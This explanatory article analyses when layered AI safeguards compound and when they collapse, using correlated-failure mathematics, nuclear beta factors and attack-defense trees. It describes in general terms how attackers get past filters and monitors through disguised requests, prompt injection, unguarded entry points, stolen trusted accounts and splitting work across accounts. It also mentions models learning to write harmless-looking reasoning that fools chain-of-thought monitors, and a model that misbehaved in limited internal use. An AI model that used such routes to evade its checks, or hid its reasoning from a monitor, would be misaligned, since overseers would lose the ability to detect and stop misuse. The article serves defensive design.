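# When layered AI safeguards compound and when they collapse to the weakest layer

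## What it means for AI safeguards to compound or collapse

Companies that offer AI models to the public use several safeguards at once. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that check what users type and what the model writes back, and have staff look for accounts that misuse the service. Engineers call this defence in depth. The idea is that if a harmful request gets past one safeguard, another may still stop it, so several imperfect safeguards can together provide good protection.

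It is hard to tell whether layered safeguards add up from how well each one works alone. Two filters that each stop 90% of attacks might together stop 99%, or still only 90%. They stop nothing from a user who has found a way to reach the model without going through either filter.

A layer is one safeguard that can stop a harmful event by itself, and a stack is several layers that protect against the same harm. A layer's miss rate is the share of attacks it fails to stop, and the joint miss rate is the share that gets past every layer. Layers compound when the joint miss rate is close to the product of the separate miss rates, or when each layer increases the resources an attacker needs. They collapse when the stack is no stronger than one of its layers.

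### The layers of a deployed service

In a chat service that runs on a large language model, an AI that reads and writes text, an input filter checks the user's message before the model answers. The filter is usually a classifier, a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless. It can stop an attack before the model writes anything, but it can use only the user's message, and a question about toxins looks much the same whether it comes from a toxicology student or a poisoner.

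The model's own refusals are another layer. Developers strengthen them through adversarial training, in which they construct attacks that make the model misbehave and then train it to handle those attacks properly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, calls the method effective but adds that attackers keep finding new attacks that work. An output filter then checks the answer, either while the model is writing it or before the user receives it, so it can assess the text that would do the damage. The report rates content filters as very effective against both accidents and misuse, though they require extra computing and are vulnerable to some attacks.

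Account monitoring tracks the person or group behind the messages over days or weeks. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, gives internal names to the groups it finds abusing them. An attacker can break a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and ask for each in a separate conversation. A filter that reads one conversation at a time finds nothing wrong, but a monitor that covers the whole account might detect the task. The model may already have answered by the time the company closes the account, so this layer protects best against harms that take many requests.

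Closing accounts also shuts out some innocent users. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the number of appeals. Filters similarly block some harmless requests, and the share they block, called the false alarm rate, limits how strict a company can make each layer.

A service with millions of users produces too many exchanges for people to read them all, so human review depends on an earlier step that selects what reviewers see. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind proposes a hierarchy for monitoring the model's own behaviour, in which a monitor that takes little compute checks all outputs and passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to more capable monitors that use more compute. If a human reviewer sits at the end of such a hierarchy, the reviewer can catch only what the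 first monitor has flagged. An attack that the first monitor doesn't flag never reaches the reviewer, so the second layer adds no protection against it.

Outside audit is the slowest layer. Auditors prevent harm by finding a broken filter or giving a company a reason to delay a release, not by interrupting a request in progress. Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research group METR among the organisations that have tested its models. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of whether developers keep to their own safety frameworks.

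Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses much the same division, with separate parts on model training, safeguards during use, account enforcement after launch, and independent testing.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Defence in depth is much older than AI services. Nuclear engineers back up a reactor's normal operation with surveillance systems and emergency plans. The US National Security Agency brought the principle to computer networks. In 1990, James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, gave the idea its best-known picture, in which each defence is a slice of Swiss cheese and the holes are its weaknesses. The holes keep changing in size and position, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

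Reason's account covers both active and latent failures. An active failure, such as a pilot's error, is immediately connected to the accident. A latent failure can lie dormant for months, as when a pharmacy stores two drugs with similar packaging side by side until somebody hands over the wrong one. In an AI service, a latent failure might be a filter that an engineer switched off for a test and forgot to turn back on.

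Critics say people apply the Swiss cheese model too broadly and with too little support from other models. Its main gap for AI safeguards is that it doesn't specify how the holes in one slice relate to the holes in the next. They can nearly line up, as they do in neighbouring slices from one block of cheese.

The leading developers all rely on defence in depth. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists it as one of five core principles, borrowed from fields such as aerospace and nuclear power, and describes layering safeguards so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". OpenAI also says it tests components individually and end to end. The end-to-end tests matter more here because only they measure the joint miss rate directly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt its safeguards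 after an internal model that works alone for long periods misbehaved in limited use. The new safeguards are based on defence in depth and a monitor that follows the whole sequence of the model's actions.

Anthropic likewise describes a safeguards team that works "across multiple layers", from usage policies and model training to real-time enforcement. Google (2026) presents the safety filters outside its models as additional layers of protection. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* explicitly uses Reason's picture, comparing the company's robot safety framework to a stack of Swiss cheese slices.

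A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, observed that developers were adopting defence in depth to limit the damage when a single safeguard fails. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that layering flawed techniques can give much stronger protection than any one of them. They compare this to public health, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail sometimes but together cut the risk of infection substantially.

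The analogy uses a case that favours layering. A mask blocks particles and a vaccine prepares the immune system, so a virus that evades the vaccine is no better at getting through the mask. With two text classifiers that learned from similar examples, an input that evades one may be more likely to evade the other. Bengio and colleagues include *independent* safeguards in their definition, but a developer still has to show that a particular stack meets that condition. They also warn that effective safeguards do not ensure safety by themselves, since developers adopt and implement them unevenly.

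The case for layering is that single methods are unreliable. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, quote the 2025 edition's finding that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs", and they conclude that redundancy is more promising than searching for one perfect technique. They then show how much the benefit depends on the techniques failing independently. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If all ten always fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate stays at 10%, which is worse than one technique that fails 1% of the time.

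### One stack with three results

A distinction that is hard to see with Dung and Mai's ten equal layers becomes clear when the layers differ in strength. Suppose three layers miss 1%, 10% and 30% of attacks, and 10,000 attacks arrive.

If the layers fail independently, a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the others miss. Out of 10,000 attacks, the weakest layer misses 30%, or 3,000. The middle layer misses 10% of those, or 300, and the strongest misses 1% of the remainder, or 3. The joint miss rate is 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0003, or 0.03%, regardless of the order of the layers.

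Now suppose that the same attacks are hard for every layer to recognise. The 100 attacks that beat the strongest layer also beat the other two, so the joint miss rate is 1%, the same as for the strongest layer alone. The safeguards have collapsed to the strongest layer, and the company is paying for two layers that add nothing. The joint miss rate cannot be higher than this as long as every attack must pass all three layers and the layers keep their separate miss rates, because any attack that beats the whole stack has also beaten the strongest layer.

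The result is worse only if attacks avoid some of the layers. Suppose the service has three entrances, such as an app, a programming interface and a partner's website, and each has only one of the three layers. An attacker who can choose will use the entrance with the weakest layer, and 3,000 of the 10,000 attacks will succeed. The safeguards have then collapsed to the weakest layer, because even if the strongest layer works well, the attacks never reach it.

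| How the attacks meet the layers | Successes per 10,000 attacks | Share that gets through | Equivalent single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three layers, independent misses | 3 | 0.03% | None; stronger than any |
| All three layers, misses overlap completely | 100 | 1% | The strongest |
| Only the layer that the attacker chooses | 3,000 | 30% | The weakest |

The proverb that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link fits only the last row. The distinction affects where to spend money on improvements. Halving the miss rate of the weakest layer, from 30% to 15%, halves the number of successful attacks when attackers can pick their entrance, because they would still pick that one, but it has no effect when the misses overlap completely. Improving the strongest layer from 1% to 0.5% halves the successes under complete overlap but does nothing about an entrance where that layer is absent.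 The remedy for overlap is a layer that fails on different attacks, and the remedy for an unguarded entrance is to put the company's existing layers there.

Real stacks can fall anywhere between these cases, and they can also do better than independent layers would. A designer who builds a layer specifically for the attacks another layer misses can push the joint miss rate below 0.03%, in principle to zero.

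### Accidents and attackers

Reason built the model for accidents, where nobody is looking for a way past the safeguards. A user who gets a dangerous answer by mistake has not studied the filters and does not come back with a better-disguised request. For hazards of this sort, the miss rate on ordinary traffic is a reasonable guide to the future miss rate.

Attackers choose the route and the method, and they can try again. If each try independently has a 0.03% chance of success, the favourable figure, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has about a 26% chance of at least one success, and 10,000 tries raise the chance to about 95%. A method that has worked once may work again, including for other people. Account monitoring helps even if it never detects the successful request, because thousands of blocked tries from one account are conspicuous and a ban cuts the series short.

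An adaptive attacker studies the defences and changes the attack in response. The miss rates that a company measured on last year's attacks then no longer apply, and multiplying three outdated rates gives a figure that looks precise but is wrong. Bengio and colleagues find that monitoring and filtering prevent many unintentional harms but are less dependable against attacks optimised to defeat them. They also cite a public effort that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. By developers' own figures, the share of these attacks that succeeded within ten tries fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained fairly high.

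Because a determined attacker may eventually get through, some developers aim to increase the effort an attack requires. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, acknowledges that no model is completely immune to prompt injection and aims to make attacks harder, costlier and more complex. Safeguards can compound in this sense even if the share of attacks that every layer misses is not tiny, as long as each layer forces the attacker to do additional work.

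### Causes of collapse

Correlated failure means that layers miss the same attacks more often than chance would predict. Disguise is a simple cause. When a user writes a request in Morse code, an old trick that many current models resist, the model may also answer in Morse code, so the input and output filters both have to see through the same disguise. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls independence "the resource that defence in depth spends" and applies the point to software that one family of AI models writes, defends and tests, where the model tends to overlook the same flaws it tends to introduce.

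A shared dependency is a component or data source that several layers rely on, or a weakness they have in common. An engineer can often find one on a system diagram before any attack, whereas correlated failure shows up in results. For instance, Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* documentation describes Google's Gemini model as an additional filter that customers can use to catch problems earlier layers miss. If the customer's main model is also Gemini, the two layers share their most important part. They may still make different mistakes, since judging a text is a different task from answering a question, and only a test on the same attacks can show how much their mistakes overlap.

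When requests can bypass a layer, the safeguards collapse to the weakest layer, or to none at all. This can happen without a clever attacker. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms for eleven months. Anthropic also deliberately lets some users work without these output filters, after staff check their organisation, policy compliance and information security. This is sensible for legitimate researchers, and it makes the vetting a layer that has to prevent much of the misuse the filters block for other users.

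An adaptive attacker can cause either kind of collapse by searching for requests that all the layers miss or for the entry point with the fewest layers. Overlap in what the layers miss can hardly matter in ordinary traffic but matter a great deal under attack, because the attacker sends only requests that they all miss.

Layers can also weaken each other. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Bengio and colleagues warn that if developers train the model to produce reasoning that such a monitor approves, the model can learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. Human review can weaken too, because people who oversee automated systems tend to trust them too much. In the example above, a reviewer who misses 1% of attacks when working alone might miss 5% after the company adds a filter, because the job seems less urgent.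 If the filter misses those same attacks, 5% get through, compared with 1% for the reviewer alone.

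## Probability models of several safeguards failing together

Engineers who study software reliability and nuclear safety have long had models to work out where a stack of safeguards falls between independent misses and completely overlapping ones. They built these models for redundant computer programs and cooling pumps, but the same arithmetic applies to AI filters and monitors.

### The product rule and the bounds

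The product rule multiplies the layers' miss rates to get the probability that they all miss, and it holds only if the layers are independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states this condition when it applies the rule to controls around a generative model.

Whether or not two layers fail independently, their joint miss rate always equals the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the share of those missed attacks that the second layer also misses. Developers usually know the second layer's miss rate on all attacks, which is a different number. Suppose a model's refusals and an output filter each miss 10% of all attacks. If the filter misses 60% of the attacks that get past the refusals, the joint miss rate is 6%, but a developer who multiplies the two overall miss rates will report 1%.

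The separate miss rates are enough to set bounds on the joint miss rate. It is at most the smallest single miss rate, which it reaches when the layers' misses overlap completely. For n layers, it is at least the sum of the miss rates minus (n − 1), or zero if that figure is negative. For example, two layers that stop 30% and 40% of attacks can stop at most 70% between them, even if they never stop the same attack, so at least 30% get through. The formula gives the same result, 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3.

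For strong layers the lower bound is zero, so two layers with miss rates of 10% and 20% can have a joint miss rate anywhere from 0% to 10%. A developer who has tested each layer only on its own can therefore guarantee only that the joint miss rate is at most 10%, the miss rate of the better layer. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for guardrails around high-impact generative AI, proves the upper bound for its own layers and calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact".

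### Correlation between two layers

To get a single figure instead of a range, one needs to know how strongly the misses go together. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient r. It is zero when the layers fail independently, positive when they tend to miss the same attacks, and negative when they tend to miss different ones. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂,

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

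*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses this formula for defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The first term is the product rule, and the second corrects for overlap. If two defences miss 10% and 20% of jailbreaks, the product rule gives a joint miss rate of 2%. A correlation of 0.2 between their misses adds 0.2 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.024, which raises the joint miss rate to 4.4%.

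A correlation of 0.2 between two layers' misses is larger than it sounds if their miss rates differ, because the layers can't miss exactly the same attacks and the correlation can't reach 1. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives the formula for the maximum correlation, which is about 0.67 for miss rates of 10% and 20%. At that maximum, the joint miss rate is 10% and the weaker layer adds nothing. For these layers, a correlation of 0.2 is therefore 30% of the way from independence to collapse.

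The product rule is most misleading for very reliable stacks, where people most want to use it, because the same correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when each layer misses fewer attacks. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, a correlation of 0.2 makes the joint miss rate 2.8 times the product. If each misses 1%, the joint miss rate is about 0.21%, or 21 times the product, and at 0.1% each it is about 200 times the product. The ratio grows because the product shrinks with the square of the miss rate, while the correction for correlation shrinks only in proportion to the miss rate.

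The second layer is still useful. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, another layer lowers the joint miss rate whenever it stops anything that the first one misses. In the example, the 20% layer stops more than half of the attacks that get past the 10% layer.

Yang converts a stack's joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent layers, each with the stack's average miss rate (the geometric mean). The pair with a joint miss rate of 4.4% is equivalent to 1.6 independent layers. Yang also tested real safeguards on 560 harmful actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% were missed by both. If their misses were independent, both would have missed only 1.1%. The pair is therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers.

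With three or more layers, the correlation between every pair isn't enough to determine how often all the layers fail together. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and every pair misses exactly 1% together, as independence predicts. The product rule gives 0.1% for all three, but the true figure can be anywhere from 0%, if no attack gets past all three, to 1%, if every pair misses the same attacks. The formula also assumes that both layers see the same input. In a deployed service, one layer may rewrite the prompt before the next receives it, and then the correlation measured on the original prompts no longer applies.

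### Attacks that are hard for every layer

A correlation coefficient describes how much failures overlap but doesn't explain why. The best-known explanation is in Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Aircraft designers wanted flight software with extremely low failure rates. One proposal was to have separate teams write programs for the same task and let the programs vote on each answer, in the hope that teams working independently would make unrelated mistakes.

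Eckhardt and Lee showed that having separate teams write programs is not enough to make the programs' failures independent across inputs. They defined an input's difficulty as the share of all the programs teams might have written for the task that would fail on it. For safeguards, an attack's difficulty is the chance that a filter built by a given method will miss it. The model assumes that filters fail independently on any particular attack, which is a favorable assumption for layering. If an attack has a difficulty of 0.3, two filters both miss it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

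Attacks arrive with different difficulties, though, and the joint miss rate is the average of the *squared* difficulty. That average always equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs from one attack to another:

joint miss rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The first term is the product rule again. The variance can't be negative, so two separately built filters of the same kind fail together more often on average than the product rule implies, unless every attack is equally hard to catch.

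Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with coins. Two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally common. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but they both land tails 26% of the time, not 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

The gap between the actual joint miss rate and the rate predicted by independence is much larger when a few attacks are very hard to catch. Suppose each of two filters misses 1% of the easier attacks, which make up 90% of the total, and 91% of the remaining hard ones. Each filter's overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 10%. If the filters failed independently across all attacks, together they would let through 1%. If they fail independently only within each group, the joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 8.3%, so the second filter stops less than a fifth of the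 attacks that the first lets through.

This happens because a miss by the first filter makes it more likely that the attack is the hard kind. That probability is 10% before either filter runs and 91% after the first filter misses, so the second filter will probably miss the attack too. The filters can fail together in this way even if they share no code or training data.

Suppose an attacker works out which attacks are hard and sends only those. Each filter misses 91% of them and the pair misses 83%, ten times the joint miss rate on the original mixture. The product rule is now correct (0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 0.83) because all the attacks are equally difficult. But each new filter removes only 9% of what remains, so it would take 49 such filters to bring the joint miss rate below 1%. The company's tests could be accurate for the mixture of attacks it tested and still be almost useless for predicting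 how often this attacker gets through.

Difficulty also affects how many layers a designer needs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, programs that fail on average once in 5,000 inputs vote by majority, and the designer wants the system to fail less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but under their model the designer needs 17, even though no more than 10% of programs fail on the hardest inputs. If more than half of the programs fail on an input, adding programs makes a wrong majority on that input more likely. This problem affects a panel of AI judges that decides by majority, but not a stack in which any one layer can block an attack.

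Experiments on programs by human teams have since rejected independence, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found 429 coincident failures among programs by AI agents where independence predicted about 115. The model is harder to use for prediction. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that estimating the difficulty of an input would require many separately written programs, which nobody has for a new project. The model's result is also an average over all the pairs of programs that developers might build, and a particular pair can be much better or worse, so somebody has to test it.

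### Deliberately different designs

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team draws on the same stock of methods, so what is hard for one is hard for all. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). In their model each design method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the variance becomes a covariance, which measures whether the attacks that are hard for one method are also hard for the other:

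joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + covariance of the two difficulties.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Deliberately different designs can therefore do better than independent ones.

Suppose one filter often misses attacks in rare languages and another often misses very long ones. Each kind makes up 10% of attacks. Each filter misses 91% of the kind it is weak on and 1% of everything else, for an overall miss rate of 10%. The first filter misses most rare-language attacks, but the second stops 99% of them, and the reverse holds for long messages. The joint miss rate is 0.19%, about a fifth of the 1% that independence would give and far below the 8.3% for two filters with the same weakness.

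The pair also does better against an attacker who concentrates on one kind of attack, letting through fewer than 1% of those attempts. But the attacker could write a long message in a rare language. If each filter performs as badly on that combination as on its own worst kind, 83% of attacks get through. The covariance was negative only because the original attacks didn't combine length with a rare language, and an adaptive attacker has a strong incentive to combine them.

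In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negatively correlated failures in a real application, and suggested that negative correlation might be little more than a mathematical curiosity. They still advised using different methods, which should usually help even if the failures remain positively correlated. For example, with five layers and three equally good methods, it is better to use two methods twice and the third once than to use one method three times and the other two once each.

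Yang's tests suggest that layers can work much better together when they use different mechanisms. A set of 174 rules that look for fixed patterns in the text of a proposed action missed 13.4% of harmful actions, and one AI judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed only 1.3%, which is close to the product of the two rates. The test had no adaptive attacker, and Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

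A weak layer can be worth adding if it differs from the existing one. The filter discussed earlier misses 10% of attacks because a tenth of them are very hard. Adding a second filter of the same kind gives a joint miss rate of 8.3%. Adding a layer that misses 80% of all attacks, but is equally good at hard and easy ones, gives 8%. This crude layer contributes slightly more to the stack, even though the second filter misses far fewer attacks on its own. Littlewood and colleagues also stress that there is a limit to how much quality one can give up for difference. If the crude layer missed 85% of attacks, the joint miss rate would be 8.5%, and the second filter would be the better choice.

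Maintenance may erode the differences that designers built between safeguards. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but can make the programs' remaining failures more alike. A company that uses the same list of successful attacks to repair all its filters could face the same trade-off.

### The beta factor

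Nuclear engineers started from records of equipment failures, including cases where one cause, such as a maintenance error or a flood, disabled several pumps at once. The simplest model they use assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group. It has one extra number, the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that come from shared causes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) describes this model as the first that analysts applied to such failures.

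Suppose each layer in a stack of safeguards misses 10% of attacks, and the beta factor is 0.1. One tenth of the misses, or 1% of all attacks, have a shared cause and get past every layer. The other misses are independent. Two layers let through about 1.8% of attacks, and three let through 1.1%. Further layers bring the joint miss rate closer to 1% but never below it. *SAGE* derives the same floor for AI guardrails: once shared causes dominate, adding layers can't justify claiming a lower miss rate. The remedy is to remove the shared cause, for example by giving one monitor its own data source.

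A single layer misses 10% of attacks in every column of this table, but the effect of adding layers depends heavily on the probability model.

| Number of layers | Independent misses | Beta factor of 0.1 | One tenth of attacks very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

Dung and Mai calculated the figure for ten independent layers. In the last column, which uses Eckhardt and Lee's model, the joint miss rate keeps falling as layers are added because each layer has a small chance of stopping even a hard attack. With a beta factor, the rate stops falling almost immediately.

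The beta factor became popular because it needs little data. An engineer can take the total failure rate from general records and estimate only the shared portion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found the results reasonably accurate for up to three or four redundant components. With more components, the model usually overstates the risk, because real shared causes often disable some components and leave the rest working. The more detailed multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models therefore use separate numbers for causes that disable two components, three components and so on. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that these two models now dominate studies of commercial nuclear plants.

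The newer data also weaken one of the original arguments for the simple model. In its 1989 guide, the Commission said that beta factors varied little between very different types of component, but Ma and colleagues find large differences. For motor-driven pumps, about 1% of failure events disable exactly two pumps at once, compared with about 3.5% of failures with environmental causes. Their starting estimates for strainers, which keep debris out of water systems, are two to three times higher than the general ones. Shared failures have also become rarer, falling from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020, which leaves less data for estimating the parameters.

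AI developers have no comparable record. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the beta factor to audits of AI agents, where an auditor that runs on the same underlying model as the system it examines may share its blind spots. It notes that safety engineers often estimate the factor with a structured checklist, which would at least make a developer list the shared dependencies. The resulting number would still describe an average mix of failures. Unlike a flood, an attacker can search for a shared weakness and, after finding one, use it every time, so even a beta factor of 0.01 gives little reassurance against such an attacker.

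### False alarms add up

Adding layers lowers the joint miss rate but also blocks more harmless requests from ordinary users, because an attack must get past every layer while any one layer can block a harmless request. If five filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, independently, the stack blocks 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of them. Whatever the correlation between layers, the stack's false alarm rate is at least the highest single-layer rate and at most the sum of all the layers' rates.

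A company usually limits the share of harmless requests it will block. If the limit is 1% and the filters raise false alarms on different requests, two filters can each block about 0.5% of harmless requests, and five can each block about 0.2%. To stay within the limit as they add filters, engineers must make each one more lenient, so each one misses more attacks.

The size of this effect depends on how well a filter separates harmful from harmless text. Suppose each filter gives every request a danger score, and the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width. Suppose also that a filter misses 10% of attacks when its threshold is set for a 1% false alarm rate. The same filter then misses 15% at a 0.5% false alarm rate and 23% at 0.2%. If misses are independent, two filters set to 0.5% each to stay within the limit jointly miss 2.3% of attacks, compared with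 1% if false alarms are ignored. Five filters set to 0.2% each jointly miss about 0.07%, which is roughly 70 times the product of their original miss rates but still far below the 10% that a single filter misses.

A second filter might not help if the two filters' misses are correlated. Two of the more lenient filters, each missing 15% of attacks, block no more than the original filter alone once the correlation between their misses reaches about 0.6. Above that, the company would block more attacks by removing one filter and making the other stricter. Under a fixed limit on false alarms, a stack can therefore do worse than its best layer would alone. This happens only if the filters tend to miss the same attacks but flag different harmless requests. Two identical filters would raise the same false alarms, so engineers would not need to make either one more lenient.

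A company can also reverse the rule and block a request only when both filters flag it. If the filters are independent, their false alarm rates multiply and their miss rates roughly add. Two such filters, each with a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, would wrongly block only 0.01% of harmless requests but let through 19% of attacks.

Testing filters one at a time can also understate how often the full stack refuses harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven safeguards and set four of them to block only 1% each of a collection of ordinary instructions. From the layers' separate results, they estimated that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts. When they ran the whole stack, it refused 83%.

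## Attack-defense trees

The product rule and its corrections apply to attacks that must get past every layer in a stack. Attackers have more than one route into most services, and the layers differ from route to route. An attack-defense tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into steps and attaches countermeasures to them. Analysts use it to calculate how likely or expensive a successful attack is across all routes.

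### From attack trees to attack-defense trees

The idea comes from reliability engineering, where fault trees show how component failures combine to cause an accident. Weiss adapted these trees to computer security in 1991, according to the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), which counts more than 30 related methods. Salter and colleagues introduced the name "attack tree" in 1998, though people often credit it to the security expert Bruce Schneier, whose magazine article about the method appeared a year later.

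The first example in *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) is opening a safe. This goal is the root, at the top of the diagram. Below it are alternative ways to reach it, such as picking the lock, cutting the safe open or learning the combination. A node with alternatives is an OR node, and the attacker needs only one of them. At an AND node, the attacker needs every step. To overhear the combination, for instance, a thief has to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the numbers. The branches end in leaves, which are steps simple enough for an analyst to estimate their cost or difficulty.

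In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because the thief can hire thugs to make threats instead. Schneier similarly concluded that doubling the length of the encryption key in PGP, an email encryption program, makes little difference when an attacker can record what the user types. He compared the longer key to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a lower fence all the way round would protect better.

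Schneier's trees contained only the attacker's actions, and the analyst changed the numbers by hand to see what a countermeasure would do. Attack-defense trees also include the defender's actions. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) defines them so that any attack node can have a countermeasure. The countermeasure can have its own AND and OR steps, and the attacker can counter it, as the defender can counter the attacker's response. For example, regular updates protect a program against attacks on known flaws, but an attacker might be able to block the updates.

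### The bottom-up calculation

An analyst starts with estimates for the leaves and works upward, node by node, until the root has a value. The rules for calculating each node's value depend on what the analyst wants to know.

| Node | Attacker's minimum cost | Probability that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Add the costs of the steps | Multiply the probabilities |
| OR | Take the cheapest option | 1 minus the product of the options' failure probabilities |
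| Step with a countermeasure | Add the cost of defeating the countermeasure | Multiply by the probability that the countermeasure fails |

If the attacker has no way to defeat a countermeasure, the analyst deletes that branch from the cost calculation.

Kordy and colleagues work through an attack on a server. An insider needs a connection to the internal network, which costs €100, and a colleague's login details, which cost €200. Stealing the machine costs €400, and a firewall blocks attacks from outside, so the cheapest attack costs €300. They then suppose that every action, including the firewall's, succeeds 40% of the time. The insider attack succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the theft with 0.4, and the outside attack, which requires the firewall to fail, with 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The chance that at least one of them works is 1 − 0.84 × 0.6 × 0.76, or about 62%, well above the 40%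 for the best single route.

Layers compound at AND nodes, where each one adds to the resources an attacker needs or multiplies the attack's probability of success by a number below one. They can collapse at OR nodes, because an attacker who wants to use as few resources as possible takes the branch that requires the least.

### A tree for an AI service

Suppose an attacker wants dangerous instructions from an AI service. One route goes through an input filter, which attacks pass 20% of the time, and an output filter, which they pass 10% of the time. Account monitoring then stops half of the attacks that remain. The other route is to steal a trusted account, which lets approved researchers work without filters. The company estimates a 5% chance that an attacker could do this.

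| Node | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the input filter AND the output filter | 0.20 × 0.10 | 2% |
| The same route, with monitoring as a countermeasure | 0.02 × (1 − 0.5) | 1% |
| Steal a trusted account | Estimate | 5% |
| Goal: either route works | 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 | 5.95% |

If the company cuts the filtered route's success rate from 1% to 0.1%, the total falls only to about 5.1%. Even perfect filters would leave it at 5%. Halving the chance of a stolen account lowers the total to about 3.5%.

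The same calculation can include an attacker's response to a countermeasure. Suppose the attacker can hide from the monitoring 40% of the time by spreading the work over several accounts. The monitoring then stops 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the remaining attacks instead of 50%, so the filtered route succeeds 1.4% of the time and the total rises to 6.3%.

The OR rule assumes that the attacker tries both routes. An attacker who has time for only one and knows which is better will steal an account and succeed 5% of the time, however good the filters are.

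Kordy and colleagues warn that the probability rules hold only if no action depends on another. In this tree, dependence matters far more within a route than between routes. If every attack that passes the output filter would also have passed the input filter, the two filters together let through 10% instead of 2%. Monitoring halves that to 5%, and the total becomes 9.75%. Dependence between the two routes has little effect because, with success rates of 1% and 5%, the chance that at least one works must be between 5% and 6%.

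### Steps that appear in several branches

The bottom-up calculation treats every branch as self-contained, which causes errors when one action helps in two branches. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) gives an example about getting into an office. Distracting the guard costs $30, sneaking in costs $80, and forging a badge, which is an option in both branches, costs $100. Choosing the cheapest option in each branch gives $30 + $80 = $110. But one forged badge works in both branches, so the cheapest attack costs $100. The calculation misses this attack because forging a badge is the more expensive option within each branch.

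With AI filters, the shared step might be a disguise for the request. Suppose a disguise works 20% of the time and, when it works, gets the attacker past both filters. An analyst who puts it under each filter as a separate leaf will calculate the chance of passing both as 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, when it is actually 20%. Drawing the disguise as one leaf with lines to both filters shows the shared dependency, but the bottom-up rules don't give the right answer for that diagram.

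*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) proves that finding a minimal attack in a diagram with shared steps is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Its method converts the diagram into a binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart. Each box represents one basic step and has two exits, one for taking the step and one for skipping it. A path passes each step at most once, so a shared step's cost is counted only once, and the cheapest path that ends in success is the cheapest attack.

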